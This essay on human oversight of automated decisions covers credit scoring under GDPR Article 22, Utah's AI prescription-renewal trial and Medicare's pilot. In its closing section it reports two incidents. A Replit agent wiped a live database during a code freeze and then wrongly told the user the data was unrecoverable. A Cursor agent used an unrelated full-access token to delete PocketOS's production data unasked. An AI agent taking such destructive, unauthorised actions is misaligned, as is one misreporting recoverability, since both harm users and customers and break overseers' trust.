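Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring a person to review an algorithm's output can do more harm than good. He examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to carry out the reviews they require, for the reasons the trials suggest. He also found that the policies legitimise systems that agencies should not be using at all, since officials and vendors can point to the reviewer as a safeguard and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed review works, and then to obtain approval through a public, democratic process.

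The grants case supports the second half of his argument better than the first. McDonald could recognise bad classifications, so human inability wasn't the main problem. But the government defended the cancellations in court by citing McDonald's supposed role as decision-maker, and his signature might have been convincing if the emails had stayed hidden.

Defenders of human review can reply that Green's evidence comes largely from reviewers who had little chance of succeeding. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff saw a computer-generated risk score, and a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. They didn't know about the fault, but they had information from the call and from other records. They were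 less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The study shows that experienced staff with independent information can do more than approve a computer's recommendations, although it was observational and doesn't show that they caught every serious error.

Green's demand for evidence in advance is compatible with this reply. Together they imply a practical standard, that an agency counting a reviewer as a safeguard should be able to show that she sees more than the model's summary, has time to read the material and has the authority to block the decision. This would have been feasible for the humanities grants. Reading 1,400 applications at one hour each would have taken about nine people a month of full-time work, and the agency already employed people who knew how to judge them.

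## Credit scores in European law: when a prediction counts as the decision

In the humanities grants case, the US government pointed to the official whose name was on the letters. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, made a similar argument when a woman challenged the score behind a refused loan. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders who bought its scores made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

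### A refused loan and a secret formula

SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but refused to reveal the factors it used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. The regional data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

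Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which was plainly automated. As for its effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though the bank itself turned OQ down.

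If the Court had treated the score as only preparation for a decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank would have made the only decision, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her that information because it hadn't decided anything. A bank could also have argued that an employee approved each refusal, which might have left neither company bound by Article 22.

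Under the ruling, a credit score counts as a decision only if the lender draws strongly on it. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks behave, and a lender that treats the score as one factor among several may not meet that condition. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to settle whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring. They had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how scores are used but not how they are produced.

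### What Article 22 forbids and allows

A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Article 22 of the GDPR extends this restriction to companies and public bodies. It is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice reads it as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

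There are three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

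Contesting a decision is difficult without knowing what went wrong. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, reports that her credit score was good. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its February 2025 ruling, Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. One suitable method is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

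In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human review, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Drivers can't earn money on the platform while their accounts are blocked, and a fine six years after their 2020 complaint doesn't restore that lost working time.

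Article 22 has no special rule for effects that can't be undone. It can cover a decision about a €10 phone contract that the customer could get elsewhere, and it doesn't require a company to delay a more serious decision until someone has reviewed it. It covers only decisions about people, so an AI agent's mistaken payment to a supplier would usually fall outside it.

### From a score to a language model's recommendation

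The Court's test should also apply to a language model that reads a loan application and writes "decline", even though SCHUFA generated no text about OQ. A credit score is a statistical prediction, usually a single number, but the GDPR's definition of profiling covers "any form of automated processing" that uses personal data to evaluate someone, including their economic situation or reliability. The test also depends on what the lender does with the output. If a bank refuses nearly everyone whose file comes back marked "decline", that word plays the same role as a low score.

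However, the test is harder to apply when a model produces text instead of a score. A bank's records can show how it treats applicants who score below a cut-off, but a written summary can influence a loan officer without recommending anything. A summary that opens with a missed payment from four years ago may be accurate and still make her more likely to refuse the loan. A court would have to compare the summary with the applicant's file to see what it emphasised or left out.

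Explanations are also harder to give. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company to explain the procedure it actually applied, and a model's written reasons may not describe that procedure, as with GPT-4o's opinions in the war-crimes appeal. A lender could give a better explanation by rerunning the application with a higher income, or without the missed payment, and telling the applicant whether the recommendation changed. It would need to keep the model version and settings used for the original recommendation, and run the model in a way that gives repeatable answers.

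When the bank runs its own model, there is no outside company to treat as the decider, so the dispute is about whether the bank's employee really makes the decision. European regulators say in their guidance that the employee's involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review".

### A lender that follows 99 recommendations in 100

Suppose a bank buys recommendations from a company that runs a language model, and a loan officer has followed 99 of the last 100. We can't tell from that rate alone whether the recommendation counts as the decision, although it sounds like the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA.

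Suppose a model recommends approving 90 loan applications and declining 10, and the loan officer follows all but one of its recommendations. A court would need to know which one she rejected. If she approved an applicant the model would have declined, she followed nine of the 10 recommendations to decline. If she declined an applicant the model would have approved, she followed all 10. The ruling in SCHUFA depended on what happened to applicants with low scores, so the share of "decline" recommendations she follows matters more than the share she follows overall.

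Two assessors can also agree often without either relying on the other. If they work separately, each is right on 95% of yes-or-no files, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the files. To agree on 99%, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Real assessors tend to find the same files easy or hard, which raises agreement, so a 99% rate is suspicious but doesn't prove reliance.

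The bank could measure reliance by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of files. Suppose the officer refuses 98% of the files the model recommends declining when she sees the recommendation, and 70% when she doesn't. Seeing it changes the outcome in at least 28 of every 100 such files, which would be strong evidence that the bank draws strongly on the model. If she refuses about 98% either way, she is mostly reaching the same conclusions on her own.

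Most banks won't have run this experiment, so a court would look at whether she opens the applicant's documents or only the model's summary, how long she spends on each file, and what happened after the one time she disagreed. UK guidance from 2019 similarly said that reviewers need the authority to override the system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for it, according to a summary by Data Protection Report (2019), a law blog. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so a bank that kept no records of how its staff review files would be in a weak position.

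The Court of Justice did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A fixed figure would be easy to apply, but a bank could easily get around it by telling its staff to overturn a few recommendations each month.

### Human oversight in the AI Act, the UK and Colorado

Other laws put the line between advice and decision in different places, and several of them are changing.

| Rule | When it applies | Main requirement | Status in late 2026 |
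|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Don't make it unless an exception applies | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An AI system is high-risk, as in credit assessment | Design it so that people can oversee and override it | Applies to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Inform the person and let her respond, contest it and obtain human intervention | In force since 5 February 2026 |
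| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An output materially influences a consequential decision | Give notice, explain adverse outcomes and offer human review | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly governs design. It requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. For most systems, it doesn't require anyone to check each output before it takes effect. The main exception is the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank could therefore break Article 22 of the GDPR by letting a system that satisfies Article 14 refuse loans without human involvement. Credit assessment systems were due to come under the high-risk rules on 2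 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed this by 16 months, the National Law Review reports.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition on solely automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, although tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, a company must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which is close to asking how strongly the decision draws on a score. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account. If the loan officer's review were a formality, the refusal could still be lawful in the UK, but the applicant would be entitled to the safeguards.

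The UK data regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance in March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The accompanying impact assessment (ICO, 2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

Colorado has the lowest threshold. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a consequential decision as one that affects a person's access to, or the terms of, things such as a job, a home, a loan, insurance or public benefits. The law applies if an automated output, such as a score or recommendation, is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. It would probably also cover the decisions of an officer who followed only 60 recommendations in 100. After a refusal, the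 bank has 30 days to describe the system's role, and the applicant can ask for a human review.

The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". The two DOGE officials who read only short grant descriptions would have failed that standard. But companies must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and no one except the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The law replaces a broader Colorado law from 2024 that never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a law firm's summary from May, warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law's start.

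Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the proposal was dropped in a draft of the first compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but it still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the wording isn't settled. Until a new law passes, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

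### Do these rules make decisions slower and worse?

Critics of such rules argue that they deny people quick and consistent decisions. A loan officer may take days over an application that a model can assess in seconds, and a buyer could lose a house while waiting for the mortgage. The trials of human reviewers described earlier also cast doubt on whether an officer would improve the model's decisions.

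The objection is stronger against a requirement to review every file than against Article 22, which allows full automation when it is necessary for a contract or the applicant consents. A lender could approve applications automatically and send only the proposed refusals to a person. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications, the model approves 800, and each review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every application would take about 333 hours, while reviewing only the refusals would take about 67. The 800 approved applicants would also get an immediate answer. The lender bears most of the loss from a bad approval, although a borrower who can't repay suffers too.

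A right to contest is also useful even if the officer is no better than the model at judging the same file, because the applicant can add information to the file. OQ, for example, said that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. A consistent model will repeat any error in the data every time, and someone has to listen to her before the data can be changed.

Consistency has another drawback when many lenders rely on the same score. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants, and their mistakes are independent. Only about one creditworthy applicant in 3,000 would be refused by all five. If the lenders all switch to one score that is wrong about 10% of creditworthy applicants, each makes half as many of these errors, but one creditworthy applicant in ten is refused by all five and can no longer get around a refusal simply by applying to another of them.

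The more serious problem with Article 22 is that it encourages companies that can't use an exception to try to escape the prohibition by paying someone to approve the model's outputs. This adds delay without adding judgment. The UK rules create a similar but weaker incentive, since a nominal reviewer might help a company avoid the safeguards. Colorado's law largely avoids this problem because the duties to notify and explain apply whether or not a person signs off on the decision. But it would still let a model refuse the loan, and no one would look at the applicant's file unless she asked.

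## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

A wrongly approved prescription can harm the patient. In January 2026, Utah announced the first state-approved US programme in which an AI system takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video. The AI is meant to advise those doctors at first and eventually send most renewals to the pharmacy by itself.

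### What Utah waived

US law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules so that a company can test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for one such company, Doctronic. As long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure, the licensing authority will not take action over the AI's renewals, or against a doctor whose only role is to be named as the prescriber.

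The waiver doesn't stop an injured patient from suing, and it doesn't bind federal regulators. The Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The list also leaves out injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

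### How a renewal works

The patient first proves her identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photograph, checks that the name matches, and looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

The AI then interviews her. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks what else she takes, to check for interactions, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends renewal. It must refer her to a doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts or her symptoms suggest the drug is causing harm. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the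 renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

### Three phases from advice to final decision

The agreement removes the doctor's review in stages.

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every case, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every case, after the AI has acted |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

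In phase 1, the AI only advises. In phase 2, its decision is final unless the pharmacist independently reviews the renewal, but a doctor reviews it afterwards and can still limit the damage. If she spots a mistake the next morning and calls the patient, he may have taken only one tablet, but after a month he may have finished the bottle. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, although the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes them as taking place "soon after" the AI issues the prescription. In phase 3, doctors never review most of the renewals.

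Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the latest published status, which is that the trial was in phase 1 after seven months. The agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it by up to a year, and there appears to be no public record of an extension or of a move to phase 2. On the published evidence, a doctor has approved every renewal so far. The arrangement in the second clinic described at the start of this subject, where the model sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy, is still a plan.

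The agreement also leaves unclear what would justify moving to the next phase. For phase 1, it lists three measures without setting a threshold for any of them: how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Doctronic must separately report complaints and any harm it learns about, but the agreement doesn't specify how much harm would stop the trial.

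### What the 91% and 97% measure

In May, the state published results for the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Press reports give two figures for how often doctors agreed with the recommendations to renew, 91% and 97%, and both are correct.

Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 72. The first doctor would agree with about 66 of these (91%) and want more information, such as a recent laboratory result, on the other six. A second doctor would review those six and find about four acceptable. At least one doctor would therefore agree with about 70 of the 72 recommendations (97%), and neither would approve the remaining two without more information.

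The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had queried. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 66 approvals, they would probably have queried some of them.

First doctors queried 9% of the AI's recommendations, and second doctors repeated about a third of those queries. If the queries had been random, second doctors would have repeated only about 9% of them. Some of those cases therefore probably did lack something important, unless the second doctors were deferring to the first.

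*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. To establish this, two doctors would have to review the same random sample of cases without seeing each other's answers. Second opinions on disputed cases can't establish it.

Press accounts of the results don't include the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If doctors reviewed 150 recommendations, for example, a 91% agreement rate would mean the true rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 95%. The reviewing doctors also worked with Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

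The AI referred 28 of every 100 requests to doctors, who thought about 19 needed a doctor and nine didn't. In its data sheet, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

The most specific public statement about harm dates from about three months into the trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately manipulate the system, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly reduced the danger to ordinary users.

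### What a clean record can rule out

If phase 1 ends with 250 cases and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same calculation that gave the 1.5% limit for GPT-5's 200 correct rulings.

If each case has a probability p of failing, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

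(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

So 250 clean cases would rule out a system that seriously harms one patient in 50, but would be very weak evidence against one that harms one in 10,000. The second system would get through phase 1 without a failure 97.5% of the time, and through both phases 1 and 2 about 88% of the time.

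Even the 1.2% bound is optimistic for this trial. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the trial averages only 1.3 patients per drug, and the most dangerous drugs may not appear at all. Some patients come back for second and third prescriptions, so their cases aren't independent. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does, the cases that the old version handled safely will be much weaker evidence about the new one.

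In phase 1, a doctor reviewed each renewal before it went out, so the absence of serious incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctor together. To estimate how much harm the AI would cause alone, the state has to count the recommendations that would have caused harm without the doctor's review.

Monthly sampling in phase 3 would detect a rare problem, but slowly. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month, of which 10 are dangerous. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one dangerous renewal. After six months, the chance rises to 95%, but by then 60 patients will have received a dangerous renewal, and doctors will have reviewed only about three of those renewals.

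### Whether agreement shows that a renewal was right

Doctors in the trial used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug, and her kidneys have deteriorated since her last prescription. The blood test that shows this is in hospital records the AI hasn't seen, and she doesn't know about it. The AI recommends renewal, the doctor reads the same interview and agrees, and the case counts as a success.

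The doctor may also agree with the AI because of automation bias, since she sees its recommendation before making her own. When they disagree, the doctor may be wrong. The agreement rate is therefore useful for finding cases to investigate, but it doesn't measure the AI's accuracy.

The evidence from before the trial has the same weakness. Doctronic's application cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while in the trial the AI has to decide whether an existing treatment is still right.

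A better test would give a second group of doctors the full medical record, hide the AI's answer and ask them to decide independently. The state could also follow patients for several months and compare their hospital visits, side effects and days without medication with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. This would take longer and need many more patients, but it wouldn't treat a doctor's opinion as the correct answer.

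### The medical board's objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

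The state refused the next day, because a doctor was already reviewing every renewal. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. The doctors' review is a good answer to the board's objection in phase 1, but the objection matters most for phase 3, when doctors would not review most renewals. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

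The board's letter describes how doctors ought to renew prescriptions, a higher standard than many patients get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) points out in a memorandum of 6 May that a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little review of recent test results. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. An AI that asks every patient about side effects may be safer than a covering doctor who asks none, even though the AI has less medical knowledge. The trial hasn't tested this, because it has no comparison group of ordinary renewals.

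### Should the AI need the patient's medical record?

The main question in the memorandum was whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has supplied, but a full health record may also show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop the drug.

The office considered three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic obtained the record or the patient had a free video appointment with one of its doctors. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend these steps and record why a patient declined. Option C would change nothing. The office chose B, arguing that A would shut out people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

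That argument is weaker than it looks, because someone with no record could still qualify under option A by accepting the free appointment. Option A would exclude only patients who decline the call or can't fit one in before their tablets run out. An appointment takes a doctor's time and makes renewal less convenient, but one conversation seems a small burden for a drug that someone may take for years.

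The office also argued that records add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it recommends questions about bleeding before each renewal, a first supply limited to 30 days, a doctor's visit around day 90 and recent test results on file. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state later reported that it had removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

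These drug-by-drug conditions are probably the most useful part of the memorandum. They bring a doctor back in for the drugs where a mistake would do the most damage, without making someone on allergy tablets wait for an appointment.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice waiver removed and the cap lifted for renewals in the trial. Doctronic has an insurance policy for AI malpractice, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, but no court has decided whether the company would have the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

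### Mello's assessment

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, takes a position between the board's and the company's. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), she accepts that patients struggle to get renewals and says the trial has meaningful safeguards. She criticises the limited evidence from before launch, the lack of a planned independent evaluation and the uncertainty about who would be responsible for errors. The state has acted on the lack of independent evaluation and started to address the question of responsibility. It lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

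She has another concern that would remain even if the AI never made a mistake. Doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients to come in, and they may find an unrelated problem during the visit, such as a lump or rising blood sugar. A correct renewal could therefore contribute to a missed cancer. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, which reduces this risk if the limits are strict enough.

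Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which approval for a narrow use leads to much wider use with less scrutiny. In October 2026, Utah added three pilots, including one in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's agreement rates for renewals would be poor evidence of how well AI handles first prescriptions, where no doctor has already chosen the drug and there is no history of how the patient tolerates it. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state did announce outside evaluators along with the new pilots.

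### The harm from missed renewals

Supporters of the trial often cite an estimate that failing to take medication as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Most of that harm has causes other than missed renewals, such as people forgetting doses, stopping because of side effects or never starting the drug. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and a quicker renewal doesn't lower its price.

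The remaining harm could still be large, because a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can handle a straightforward request in minutes. A long wait makes a wrong refusal more harmful, so a somewhat riskier renewal can be justified. After three months, however, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It will therefore not know how much good the faster service does when it decides whether to remove the doctor's advance review.

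The blood thinner apixaban can cause serious bleeding in a patient who should have stopped taking it, but a patient who runs out may have a stroke. A short renewal, with a doctor's review before it ends, reduces both risks and limits the AI's decision to 30 days of treatment instead of 90.

### Medicare's pilot and the power to refuse

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, started a pilot called WISeR in January 2026 to reduce unnecessary treatment. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, companies use AI to help screen doctors' requests for certain procedures, such as nerve-stimulator implants and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. If a request appears not to meet Medicare's coverage rules, only a licensed clinician can refuse it. The pilot excludes emergency care and services where a long delay would put the patient at substantial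 risk.

If the clinician refuses a request, the patient's doctor can submit it again, or provide the treatment and appeal if Medicare won't pay. In practice, a refusal becomes final when the doctor or patient gives up, which can happen quickly if the patient is in pain or can't risk the bill. The clinician's review may be a formality. The role of the "humans in the loop" is one of the main concerns in *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in insurers' decisions.

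Utah's AI also isn't supposed to make the final decision to refuse a renewal on medical grounds, since it refers doubtful cases to a doctor. But if it can't read the label or match the patient's name, the patient gets a message saying it can't help, with an email address for technical support. This leaves the patient without tablets even though nobody has made a medical decision. For a patient with no regular doctor, the message may be as final as a refusal.

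Once Utah reaches phase 3, its programme and Medicare's would follow a similar rule, letting software approve requests but leaving refusals to a person. The rule suits Medicare fairly well, because a wrong approval often just wastes money, although it can also lead to needless surgery. It suits prescriptions less well, because a wrong renewal can injure the patient directly. Approvals and refusals may therefore need different rules, and the stricter one should apply to whichever decision would be harder to undo if it were wrong, not always to refusals.

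Medicare pays the screening companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they gain from refusals, whereas Doctronic is selling a renewal service and has more to gain from approvals. In phase 3, Doctronic's doctors would handle the cases the AI was cautious about, while at least 90% of the AI's approvals would go unreviewed. Reviewing every approval would remove most of the time saved, but doctors could vary the share they review by drug, checking every renewal of a blood thinner before it goes out and only one in fifty for allergy tablets.

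## AI agents that delete data and send money

In Utah's trial, a pharmacist can still question a renewal the AI has sent. An AI agent with access to a company's computers may do damage before anyone sees its output.

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands or one that makes payments. It writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. Often a single setting determines whether the software waits for a person's approval or runs the request at once. Without that wait, the action may become impossible to undo within a second.

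### A live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. The app's database held real records of executives and companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also required the agent to show him each proposed change and get his explicit permission before making it. SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven more warnings in capital letters.

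None of this limited what the agent could do. Lemkin hadn't realised that the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which the agent could write to. When the database appeared to be empty, the agent ran "npm run db:push". Developers typically use this command to make a database's structure match the program's code, but it can also delete data. Lemkin lost 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

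The details of the command come from the agent's replies, which Lemkin posted as screenshots. In one reply, the agent wrote that it had run the command "because I panicked". An agent could plausibly write this after a disaster whatever the cause, so it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command. The deletion itself is better established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it in a statement quoted in Fortune (2025).

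The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked, as he wrote in a post reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, but the agent had no access to that documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered.

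Replit then separated the test database from the live one and restricted the agent to the test database by default. It also improved rollbacks, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes restoring a live database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on one of Replit's paid plans. Separating the databases probably matters most, because it protects live data even if the model ignores every instruction. SaaStr still doubts that anyone can enforce a true freeze on such a service.

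### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into login details that didn't match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

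To do this, the agent needed a token, a long password that programs use to identify themselves. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent Railway a single request, "volumeDelete", with the volume's ID. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the live database and the backups stored with it, which Crane says took nine seconds.

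The rule in the agent's instructions, as the agent later quoted it, prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requested them. Git is a tool that tracks versions of code, so the rule didn't explicitly cover deleting a storage volume. A sensible engineer would have understood that its purpose extended to databases. But a written rule gives weak protection if it relies on an agent to fill its gaps and the agent has already misunderstood the situation.

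Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway eventually recovered all the data, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Recovering the data could not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

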